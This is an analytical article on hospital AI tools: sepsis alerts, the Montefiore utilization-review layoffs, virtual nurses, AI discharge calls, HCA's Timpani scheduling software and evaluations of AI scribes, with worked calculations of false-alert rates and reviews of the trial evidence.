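Far more hospitals use sepsis alerts than use CONCERN. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used to build the model. It was one of several that found the model poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis.

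Researchers often measure this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83 for the first model in external tests. One suspected cause of these results was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point may add little.

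Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version applied the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the second uses decision trees trained on each hospital's patients. Epic also trained the second version to predict sepsis as defined by current clinical criteria.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. That could be enough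 time to change treatment, but the study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second. Moving to the second version is worthwhile, but a hospital can't copy another hospital's alert settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37.

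The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if there was no blood count yet, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%.

### How many alerts are false

Staff need to know how likely an alert is to be correct, which is its *positive predictive value*. This depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the share of patients who develop the condition, sensitivity is the share of those patients whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone. The formula is:

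positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients studied developed sepsis, and the software had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. For every 1,000 patients, it therefore flagged 25 of the 41 who developed sepsis and 163 of the 959 who did not. Only 13% of the flagged patients (25 of 188) had sepsis.

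The other sites did better:

| Per 1,000 patients | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Correctly flagged | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Falsely flagged | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| False alerts per true alert | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |

These are calculations from Wong and colleagues' rounded figures. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest specificity, but it had more false alerts per true one than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If only 1% of Michigan's patients had sepsis, the same software would produce 28 false alerts for every true one.

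The table counts each patient once, but the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so the same patient can cross the threshold repeatedly. Only one in every 21 to 35 high scores was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Lowering the threshold would catch more sepsis cases but also produce more false alerts.

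A warning system can have high accuracy even when many of its alerts are false. Rossetti's presentation reports that CONCERN's accuracy was above 97% both on wards and in intensive care, but its positive predictive value was 81% on wards and 43% in intensive care. The intensive-care figures imply that about 2.4% of cases involved deterioration. A program that never raised an alert would therefore have been right about 97.6% of the time, slightly more often than CONCERN, but would have missed every case of deterioration.

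CONCERN's 81% is not directly comparable with Epic's 13% to 26%. The 81% comes from model development, and the events CONCERN predicts include calls to the hospital's emergency team. Nurses often make those calls, so the figure partly measures how well the model predicts that a worried nurse will ask for help. The trial's results on deaths are better evidence of CONCERN's value.

Alerts that are mostly false can still be useful if checking them is quick and the ward has time to do it. Kaiser had other nurses check the alerts first. Suppose remote nurses screened Michigan's 188 alerts per 1,000 patients and dismissed 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. The ward would get about 56 alerts, 42% of them correct. At five minutes per alert, the screening would take nearly 16 hours of nursing time, and the remote nurses would wrongly dismiss the alert for about one patient with sepsis.

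## American hospitals that gave nurses' tasks to software and remote staff

Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses in July 2026, a few months after its nurses went on strike and won contract terms on AI. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says AI software took their jobs. Montefiore calls this inaccurate and misleading. None of the 12 worked at the bedside, but other American hospitals have given bedside tasks to software or remote staff. Remote nurses question new patients by video, software phones discharged patients, and the country's largest hospital chain uses an algorithm to draw up nurses' rotas.

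### The layoffs at Montefiore

The 12 nurses worked in utilization review. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* explains that such nurses read patients' files to check that care is medically necessary and covered by insurance, so that the hospital gets paid. According to the union's press release, NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the 12 also reviewed insurers' refusals and argued for the patient.

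Some of this work is clerical and some needs clinical judgement. Suppose a woman recovering from pneumonia has normal oxygen levels in bed, but they drop whenever she walks to the bathroom. A simple program can send her chart to the insurer, but an experienced nurse would point out that the low reading after walking is why she can't go home yet. If nobody does, the insurer may refuse to pay for another night, and the hospital must appeal, absorb the cost or discharge her too early.

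When the nurses returned from their 41-day strike in February, they had to start using a Datavant tool that shortens the process of sending patients' information to insurers. Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026) reports that they thought the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike. They were still told to use it after the number of cases returned to normal. On 28 May the hospital wrote to all 12 nurses that their jobs would end in 45 days.

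Datavant's website calls it an AI platform. A Montefiore spokesperson described the tool as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", but did not tell Prism whether it uses AI. Ajita Mathew, a nurse at Montefiore, told the Bronx Times that managers had said Datavant was not AI. The managers said someone would click on the relevant parts of a chart to send them to the insurer, but the nurses couldn't tell whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

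Much of this could be true at once, since the tool may handle only paperwork and Montefiore may have decided that it could do without the clinical part of the job. In that case, neither staff nor software would now be exercising the judgement that the nurses did. But in December The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reported that the nurses believe managers are doing some of the work, which the contract reserves for union members.

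The contract seemed to cover these layoffs. Under a clause quoted in Hughes (2026), *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, Montefiore must meet the union if "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, to avoid those effects. The union says no such meeting took place, so it filed a first grievance, or formal complaint. Montefiore's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. The Rupture Brief found no ruling on either grievance.

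A clause like this is weak protection. It applies only if someone can show that a product is AI, and a hospital that buys the service from another company has little reason to find out. Even then, the clause requires only a meeting. Marilyn Shuler, who lost her post after 39 years at Montefiore, made a more useful demand to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". That would protect patients whether or not the tool was AI, and the tool would assist nurses instead of replacing them.

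NYSNA warns that complicated cases may be dropped and that some patients' surgery may never be approved. The prediction is plausible, but NYSNA is defending its members' jobs. Montefiore could test it by checking its own records for whether, after July, insurers refused claims more often, the hospital overturned fewer refusals, and patients waited longer for approval.

The layoffs could also have eased a shortage, since Montefiore's nurses had complained during the strike that the emergency department was understaffed. Twelve nurses working 36 hours a week could keep two or three more nurses on duty there around the clock. The laid-off nurses' contract lets them use seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, but some are retiring instead. Shuler had spent six years in utilization review, and after that long a nurse may be unable or unwilling to return to twelve-hour shifts on a ward.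 A plan that assumes every nurse replaced by software will move to patient care will therefore overestimate how many nurses patients gain.

### Nurses on a video screen

A *virtual nurse* is a nurse who works with ward patients by video from another place, often with AI monitoring. Virtual nurses mostly take on tasks that involve talking, reading and typing. They can ask a new patient about allergies and medicines, explain the treatment plan before discharge, do the second check on a risky drug, or advise a newly qualified colleague. Ward staff still do all the hands-on work, including turning patients, taking them to the toilet, dressing wounds and putting in drips. They also do much of the observation, because a camera may not show that someone's skin is clammy.

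The ward gains less time than the virtual nurse spends. In a hypothetical ward with 30 patients who stay five days on average, six arrive and six leave each day. If a virtual nurse handles half an hour of the bedside nurse's talking and paperwork for each of these 12 patients, that is six hours of work. But if the bedside nurse needs ten minutes per patient to set up the screen, read the virtual nurse's notes and deal with whatever came up, the ward gains four hours a day. With five nurses on each of two shifts, that is 24 minutes per nurse.

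In this example the hospital uses six hours of nursing time to free four. This can still be worthwhile, because patients get an unhurried, uninterrupted explanation of their medicines. The arrangement relieves a shortage only if the virtual nurses would not otherwise be working on a ward. Nurses with bad backs, or close to retirement, may welcome such a job, and the United States has many licensed nurses who don't work at the bedside. If the hospital recruits its virtual nurses from its own wards, it makes the shortage there worse.

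Video monitoring also creates work on the ward. A virtual nurse who sees a patient trying to climb out of bed can speak to him through the screen, but if he ignores her, someone nearby has to hurry to the bedside. Nurses interviewed for IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* said they understood the purpose of AI monitoring but often got a barrage of false alarms, some set off by a patient having a bowel movement. A remote nurse can filter out such alarms before they reach the ward, as at Kaiser Permanente, but if she passed them all on, she would add to the interruptions there.

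### Phone calls made by AI

Some hospitals use AI phone agents to check on patients after discharge. The software turns the patient's speech into text, a language model composes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The hospital decides what the call covers. The agent might ask a patient with heart failure whether she has collected her tablets, whether she weighs herself every day, and when she will next see a doctor. If she reports sudden weight gain or trouble breathing at night, the agent should transfer her to a nurse.

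Where nurses used to make these calls, the agent substitutes for them. But many hospitals have never had enough staff to phone every patient, and at those hospitals an agent can call some patients who would otherwise not have been called. Those patients may benefit even if the agent misses some problems, unless they take a friendly call as a sign that they don't need to see a doctor.

Makers commonly test such agents on simulated calls. Clinicians play the patients, and they or other clinicians grade the agent's answers for accuracy and possible harm. This is a sensible first step because it can reveal dangerous advice before any patient hears it. More calls make rare errors easier to find but can't rule them out. If testers find no dangerous errors in 10,000 calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a health system that made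 200,000 calls a year could have about 60 calls with dangerous errors.

Even that limit assumes that real calls resemble the test calls. A nurse playing a patient speaks clearly and knows which symptom to mention, but a real patient may be hard of hearing, hand the phone to his son, or say he is "a bit tired" when he can no longer climb the stairs. In the fictional night shift that Wells and Park based on nurses' accounts, an older man throws a shoe at an on-screen AI "nurse" that is supposed to explain a discharge but can't understand his accent.

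Grading what the agent says can also overlook what it failed to ask. Suppose a hospital has its agent call 1,000 patients, of whom 20 need urgent help. If 30% don't pick up, the agent reaches 14 of the 20. If it recognises the problem in 80% of those, it finds 11 and misses nine, even though everything it said could be medically correct. A fairer test would randomly assign patients to a call from the agent, a call from a nurse or no call, and count emergency visits and deaths in each group, including among patients who never answered.

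### How Timpani schedules nurses at HCA

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, uses AI to schedule nurses' shifts, a task that belonged to nurse managers. It developed the software, Timpani, with the data company Palantir. Timpani takes thousands of inputs, such as nurses' preferences, skills and scheduling rules, and tries millions of combinations to find the best schedule for a unit, according to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025). An HCA executive interviewed in Becker's Hospital Review's *The 'immediate value' of AI at HCA* said that Timpani also uses patient volumes and forecasts, and makes staffing recommendations after the schedule is posted.

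HCA introduced its Timpani scheduling software at nine sites in 2023 and had extended it to roughly 130 of its 190 locations by October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises a Wired investigation published that month, which was based on interviews with nurses at several of these sites. The nurses said that Timpani often scheduled too few people or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, described recent shifts with four colleagues, none of them experienced. Although nobody was absent, care was missed because the most seriously ill patients had to wait while she helped her colleagues with milder cases.

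HCA replied that it was wrong to describe Timpani as designed to cut staffing at patients' expense. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote in July that it had reduced the hours managers spent on scheduling and the use of expensive contract nurses, and had improved retention. He also wrote that more than 98% of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences". That figure doesn't contradict Retzloff. For example, a four-week schedule with two shifts a day contains 56 shifts, and could include a good mix overall but still leave one nurse with four beginners on a Sunday night. HCA would need to report the mix on each shift for anyone to judge safety.

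HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses to work on an average of 1% of the days they ask to have off. Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri, said that less than a year after Timpani arrived, essentially every nurse at the facility had been scheduled to work on a day they had asked to have off. If a nurse made 50 requests a year and each had a 1% chance of being refused, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 40%. Each nurse would have to make about 300 requests for that chance to reach 95%. So either Barker's hospital does much worse than the average, or the account is exaggerated. HCA could settle which by publishing the figure for each hospital.

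The 1% figure also excludes requests to work particular shifts. Retzloff asked for 50 over four months, and more than half the time Timpani gave her different ones, often on consecutive days, which can exhaust a nurse even if she gets every day off she requested.

### Who can change the schedule

HCA says nursing leaders make the final decisions. In HCA's 2025 account, Chesaney Leach, a director at a Tennessee hospital, told nurses worried about machine errors that she would review the schedules herself. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules, but problems now go to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the nurses. Retzloff and Barker said that after a refusal, attempts to swap shifts succeed only about half the time. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, says Timpani removes local managers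 from staffing decisions.

Both descriptions could be accurate for different hospitals or years. "Nursing leaders" could also include people at headquarters. Where the decision is made matters for safety because a local manager knows things that are hard to enter into software, such as that two nurses work badly together or that a patient's family needs a familiar face. Whoever oversees the software needs the time, knowledge and authority to overrule it. A central team has the authority, but it lacks much of the knowledge if it never talks to the ward.

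Central review has some advantages. Local managers have favourites, and a nurse who is new or unpopular may get a fairer schedule from an algorithm. Leach also said she now has more time to talk to staff and help with patients. But some of the work may have moved from managers to nurses. If Timpani saves a manager ten hours on each schedule, and 40 nurses each spend 15 extra minutes swapping shifts and writing appeals, the ward saves no time overall.

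Barker said that several colleagues had quit over Timpani and that injuries at work rose in its first year, while Schlosser reports better retention across the company. Neither of these simple comparisons over time shows what caused the change. About 500 nurses at Barker's hospital have filed a grievance that is likely to go to arbitration. National Nurses United says HCA has refused its requests for information about the software. In a lawsuit filed in July, Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, alleged that the company routinely deleted data that Timpani uses, which prevented anyone from auditing the software, and that it fired her for raising concerns. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired reported the case.

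### Matching nurses to predicted demand

Many of these complaints concern how Timpani treats nurses, but staffing algorithms also raise a question about how many nurses a shift needs. AMA's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* describes Timpani as helping leaders forecast staffing needs from expected patient demand. In principle this could make wards safer without adding nurses. Imagine an emergency department that needs ten nurses on half its shifts and 12 on the other half, and a forecast that is right 80% of the time for both kinds of shift:

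| Staffing plan | Average nurses per shift | Shifts with too few nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | None |
| Always 11 | 11 | Half, by one nurse |
| 10 or 12, following the forecast | 11 | One in ten, by two nurses |

If a department that always had 11 nurses followed the forecast, its costs would stay the same and its total shortfall would fall by 60%. A department that always had 12 would save about 8% of its nursing hours, but would now be two nurses short on one shift in ten. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so whether forecasting cuts costs safely depends on how well staffed the hospital was before and whether it can call in extra nurses when the forecast is wrong.

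It also depends on what the hospital measures. Patient flow, meaning how long people wait and how quickly they leave the department, is easy to get from computer records. But nurses under pressure can keep patients moving by skipping or delaying care in ways that waiting times would not show. They may give a painkiller an hour late, leave an older man on a hard trolley without turning him, or send someone home with a hurried explanation. An average can also hide the worst shifts, because patients on nine well-staffed shifts outnumber those on one understaffed shift. A convincing study would also measure missed care, medication errors, deaths and return visits, and report them separately for the shifts on which the forecast was too low. It would follow staff for a year or more, since nurses who get their shifts at short notice may leave long after the savings appear in the accounts.

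### What AI Now found

The broadest criticism of these tools comes from the AI Now Institute's November 2026 study by Wells and Park, which examines Timpani, Oxevision and Epic's AI for patient charts. According to 格隆汇's Chinese news summary, *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), the researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United.

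Wells and Park also compiled an inventory of AI tools that a nurse encounters in a typical day. They started with the tools the focus groups mentioned, added others from industry and news sources, and revised the list after the workshop. They left out older scoring systems that add up points by fixed rules. They argue that technical benchmarks aren't enough to judge a tool, because AI also changes what nurses do and who has power over them.

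Some nurses said AI had made their work harder. They reported that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely understaffed. The study also found that hospitals often introduce AI without telling nurses what will change, that little independent evidence supports the makers' claims, and that it is unclear who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

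AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the institute's health research as "independent, participatory, and action-oriented", so AI Now does not present itself as neutral. The participants in its study came from a union that campaigns against these tools. NYSNA, the union at Montefiore, is affiliated with the same national union. The complaints in New York, in Wired's investigation and in AI Now's study therefore come partly from one organisation and shouldn't count as three independent findings. HCA objected that the views of 16 union members can't measure how well its software works, and said that Timpani had saved nurse managers a great deal of time.

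HCA is right about measurement, and the researchers acknowledged that their sample was too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. But interviews can reveal problems that nobody had thought to count. One reliable account of an intensive care unit short of nurses is enough to justify checking every other unit's schedules.

Results from larger surveys are more mixed. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that the share of nurses who use AI every day has doubled to 32%, mainly for patient education, communication and administration. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said that their behaviour was tracked. Nurses may well welcome help with drafting leaflets but resent having a program decide when they work.

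HCA is unusually well placed to find out whether Timpani harms patients or staff, because it introduced the software in waves. For several years, some of its hospitals had Timpani and others did not yet have it. If HCA has kept the data, it could compare injuries, resignations, missed care and deaths in the two groups before and after each wave. This would be far better evidence than the company's averages or 16 nurses' recollections.

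## AI that writes clinical notes

American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on electronic documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026). Hospitals hope to recover some of that time with ambient scribes, which draft the note from the conversation with the patient. Scribes are meant to assist clinicians, but they become a substitute for staff if planners plan for fewer posts because of the time saved, as England's draft workforce plan might.

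### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe turns the sound from a microphone into a transcript. A language model then picks out what seems clinically relevant and writes it up as a note or letter, usually following a template the clinician has chosen. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and approves it for the patient's record.

With ordinary dictation, the doctor chooses every word. An AI scribe has to interpret a conversation as well as transcribe it, so it can leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out.

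In Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), clinicians in London described errors at every stage of the AI scribe's work. Microphones cut out, so the scribe wrote its note from an incomplete transcript. It made mistakes when speakers had strong accents or several people talked at once. Sometimes the transcript was fine but the note was wrong, with "mother" instead of "father" or a made-up number of times a child had vomited. The scribe often dropped negative findings such as "no weight loss", which doctors record to show that they checked for something serious. It also missed anything that nobody said aloud, including much of what clinicians found when they examined patients.

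The clinician's check is the last chance to catch these errors, and it relies heavily on memory because some clinicians found the transcript too long to be worth consulting. One feared that busy colleagues would paste the draft into the record and miss errors.

### Trials with doctors in clinics

The first large randomised trial took place at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe, for two months from November 2024. Compared with doctors who had no scribe, Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes. DAX users spent 1.7% less, which could easily be due to chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* gives these savings as 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 for DAX. With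 Nabla, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes a day.

However, doctors with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit, or 26 minutes a day for a doctor who used it with all 20 patients. The daily estimate is probably too high, since doctors could have chosen to use the scribe in the visits where it helped most.

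A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin found a similar time saving. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using a scribe in one of three six-week waves, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*. Clinicians still waiting for a scribe served as the comparison group. The same design could have tested Oxevision fairly. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the scribe's maker gave the investigators no funding.

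Rotenstein and colleagues' study is much larger, but it was not randomised. At five American academic health systems, they compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who did not, before and after adoption. For every eight scheduled hours with patients, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Those who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation. At four of the five systems clinicians chose whether to adopt, so some of the difference may reflect who volunteered.

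These results suggest that a doctor who uses a scribe regularly may save 15 to 30 minutes a day. Clinicians' own estimates are less reliable than computer logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours each week, but the logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day among frequent users, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a review of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload but rated most of the studies low quality.

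Scribes seem to relieve burnout more than their time savings would suggest. In the UCLA trial, both groups with scribes improved by nearly 3 points on a 10-to-50 scale of burnout and working conditions, although DAX saved almost no time. Work exhaustion also fell in Wisconsin, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on Rotenstein and colleagues' study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved was unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Scribes may also help because doctors no longer have to listen, remember and type at once. Alternatively, because doctors knew whether they had a scribe, those who did may have answered the surveys more favourably.

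*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but it had no comparison group, which makes it weaker evidence. The study that measured 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout.

Doctors in the UCLA trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies happened "occasionally", with ratings averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The trial does not provide an error rate. "Occasionally" could mean one note in ten or one in a hundred, and doctors could only report the errors they noticed.

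### The Great Ormond Street evaluation

The Great Ormond Street report gives the final results of the London pilots that English officials cited in support of the health plan. It covers 17,452 patient encounters between May 2024 and April 2025, in hospitals, a GP surgery, a mental health service, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service. All the sites used a scribe from Tortus, a British company.

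In a non-randomised study, observers timed 104 volunteer clinicians at five sites, first during ordinary appointments and then during appointments with the AI scribe. The median share of an appointment in which the clinician gave the patient full attention rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, while median appointment length fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of full attention per appointment, which rose from 12.9 to 14.6 minutes despite the shorter appointments.

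Comparing each clinician with themselves removes differences between fast and slow doctors, but other changes between the two periods could still have affected the results. Clinicians also had training and support with the scribe, and both they and the observers knew when it was on. More importantly, the timings left out work done after the patient had gone. If a doctor stopped typing during the appointment but spent three minutes correcting the draft afterwards, the appointment would be shorter but the doctor would have saved no time. This later work probably didn't cancel the whole benefit, because clinicians were happier with the time it took to review notes and finished more of them by the end of a session.

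The report's claim that the scribe improved documentation quality has little support. In an earlier simulation with actors, reviewers rated all of the scribe's notes good or very good, compared with 43% of ordinary notes. When the team repeated the exercise with real patients, it found no consistent improvement, and the reviewers agreed so poorly with each other that the team stopped scoring notes. In the final phase, the team instead asked clinicians, who were no more satisfied with the accuracy or completeness of their notes than before.

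Simulations may overstate the benefits of scribes in other ways. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut the share of a simulated visit spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%. That is a much larger reduction than trials in real clinics have found, yet the simulated visits were not significantly shorter.

### Why nurses may save less

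None of these studies tested scribes with nurses looking after ward patients. Rotenstein and colleagues included nurse practitioners, grouped with physician assistants, and this group saved more time than doctors did. But a nurse practitioner in a clinic sees patients by appointment and writes notes much as a doctor does.

A ward nurse's record consists mostly of short entries, such as a blood pressure, a pain score, or how much a patient has drunk. Typing a number takes a few seconds, so an AI scribe can save little time, and the nurse still has to check that it entered the number in the right field for the right patient. If the scribe saves three seconds on each entry but needs two seconds of checking, a nurse who makes 150 entries in a shift gains two and a half minutes, which a doctor may save on one long letter.

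Wards are also a harder setting for an AI scribe. A doctor in a clinic usually talks to one patient behind a closed door, while a ward nurse moves between several patients who may share a room. Nurses do much of their work silently and would have to describe it aloud for the scribe to record it. A clinician in the London evaluation felt robotic announcing each leg raise during an examination. Another team waited until the patient had left before telling the scribe about worrying findings, which a nurse on a shared ward can't easily do.

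Ambulance crews are the closest comparison in the London evaluation because they also work on the move, with relatives and bystanders talking. When taking a patient to hospital, seven ambulance clinicians spent 41 minutes at the scene with the scribe, compared with 44 without it. However, they took 15 minutes instead of 14 to become available again after handing the patient over, and they saw about as many patients per shift as before. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gains were smaller than in clinics.

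An AI scribe could plausibly save nurses time on work that resembles a clinic appointment, such as interviewing new patients, explaining medicines before discharge and handing over to the next shift. A trial would need to measure the time spent checking drafts as well as the time saved on typing, and whether nurses left less care undone.

### Ontario's scribe programme

Ontario has one of the largest public AI scribe programmes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, set up a list of approved vendors in April 2025 under a three-year arrangement described in its *Tender-20123*. More than 5,000 doctors take part, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Clinicians may also buy scribes not on the list.

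Before approving the vendors, Supply Ontario gave them all the same two recordings of simulated appointments and asked medical professionals to check the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reports that all 20 approved vendors' systems made errors:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
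- Nine invented information or added steps to the treatment plan, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six did so in both.

Some notes included "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A doctor who read that later might not look for lumps, thinking a colleague had already examined the patient for them.

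These figures are shares of vendors, not of notes. The 20 vendors each produced notes from the same two recordings, for a total of 40 notes. If each of the 12 vendors that got the drug wrong did so in only one note, 30% of the notes had the error. Because the recordings were the same, one mumbled drug name could account for many of the 12 vendors' errors. But the test could also have made the systems look better than they were. Vendors produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they had to declare that they had not edited it.

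Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in doctors' appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but testing is meant to decide which systems doctors should use, and Supply Ontario approved all 20 of these. A better defence is that the systems have changed since. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the findings apply only to tools in use up to summer 2025. Newer versions may well make fewer mistakes, and Ontario could check this cheaply by repeating the test with more recordings.

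The scoring explains how inaccurate systems got through. Vendors needed 371 points out of 530:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Contract terms | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Training, pricing and other business matters | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |

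No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass easily. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else, because Ontario presence was worth 159 of the 530 points and the pass mark was 371.

Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future but has not agreed to give accuracy or security more weight. It argues that vendors also had to meet mandatory requirements before scoring began. But vendors only had to declare that they met them, and 11 of the 20 provided no independent security audit or certification. Ontario doctors who use scribes, writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026), consider this reliance on vendors' own claims more important than the invented content that made headlines.

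A list of approved tools is still useful. In September 2024, before Ontario had one, a former hospital employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

Under the guidelines, doctors in the programme should review every note, but the software doesn't require them to confirm that they have. The auditor general wants a compulsory sign-off, and Supply Ontario is looking into whether it is feasible. A sign-off would make it clear who is responsible for an error. It might not help doctors catch many more errors, because a doctor in a hurry can click a button without reading the note.

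### NHS England's rules

NHS England issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, under the guidance NHS organisations should use only scribes that have been through a safety and compliance assessment and are registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements meant to show that their systems are accurate.

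These rules are stricter than Ontario's because they treat a scribe as a medical device rather than as office software. But Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare their own compliance, so registration doesn't show that an independent reviewer has compared the scribe's notes with what people said. The rules also depend on staff following them, and Great Ormond Street Hospital reports that some clinicians and GP practices have started using scribes without checking whether they meet essential security standards.

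Its team helped to develop a further test, NHS T.E.S.T., which gives its highest rating only to products with strong evidence of benefit, such as a randomised trial or a large NHS study. A hospital that required this rating would learn more than it could from registration, if the evidence covered errors as well as time.

### Where the saved time goes

Clinicians in the American study used little of the time they saved for extra appointments. Scribe users saw about half a patient more per week, on top of roughly 28. A clinician with 24 scheduled patient hours a week would spend about 40 fewer minutes in the electronic record. If half an extra visit took 15 of those minutes, 25 would be left for longer conversations, other work or a break. The study did not measure how clinicians used the remaining time.

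It is unclear whether clinicians used the saved time to rest. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight patient hours, which could be due to chance, though the fall of 6.2 minutes among women was statistically significant. In London, some clinicians said they now finished their notes during the clinic and went home earlier. An emergency department doctor doubted that the scribe had saved them any time, but thought the NHS was "getting more doctor time out of me".

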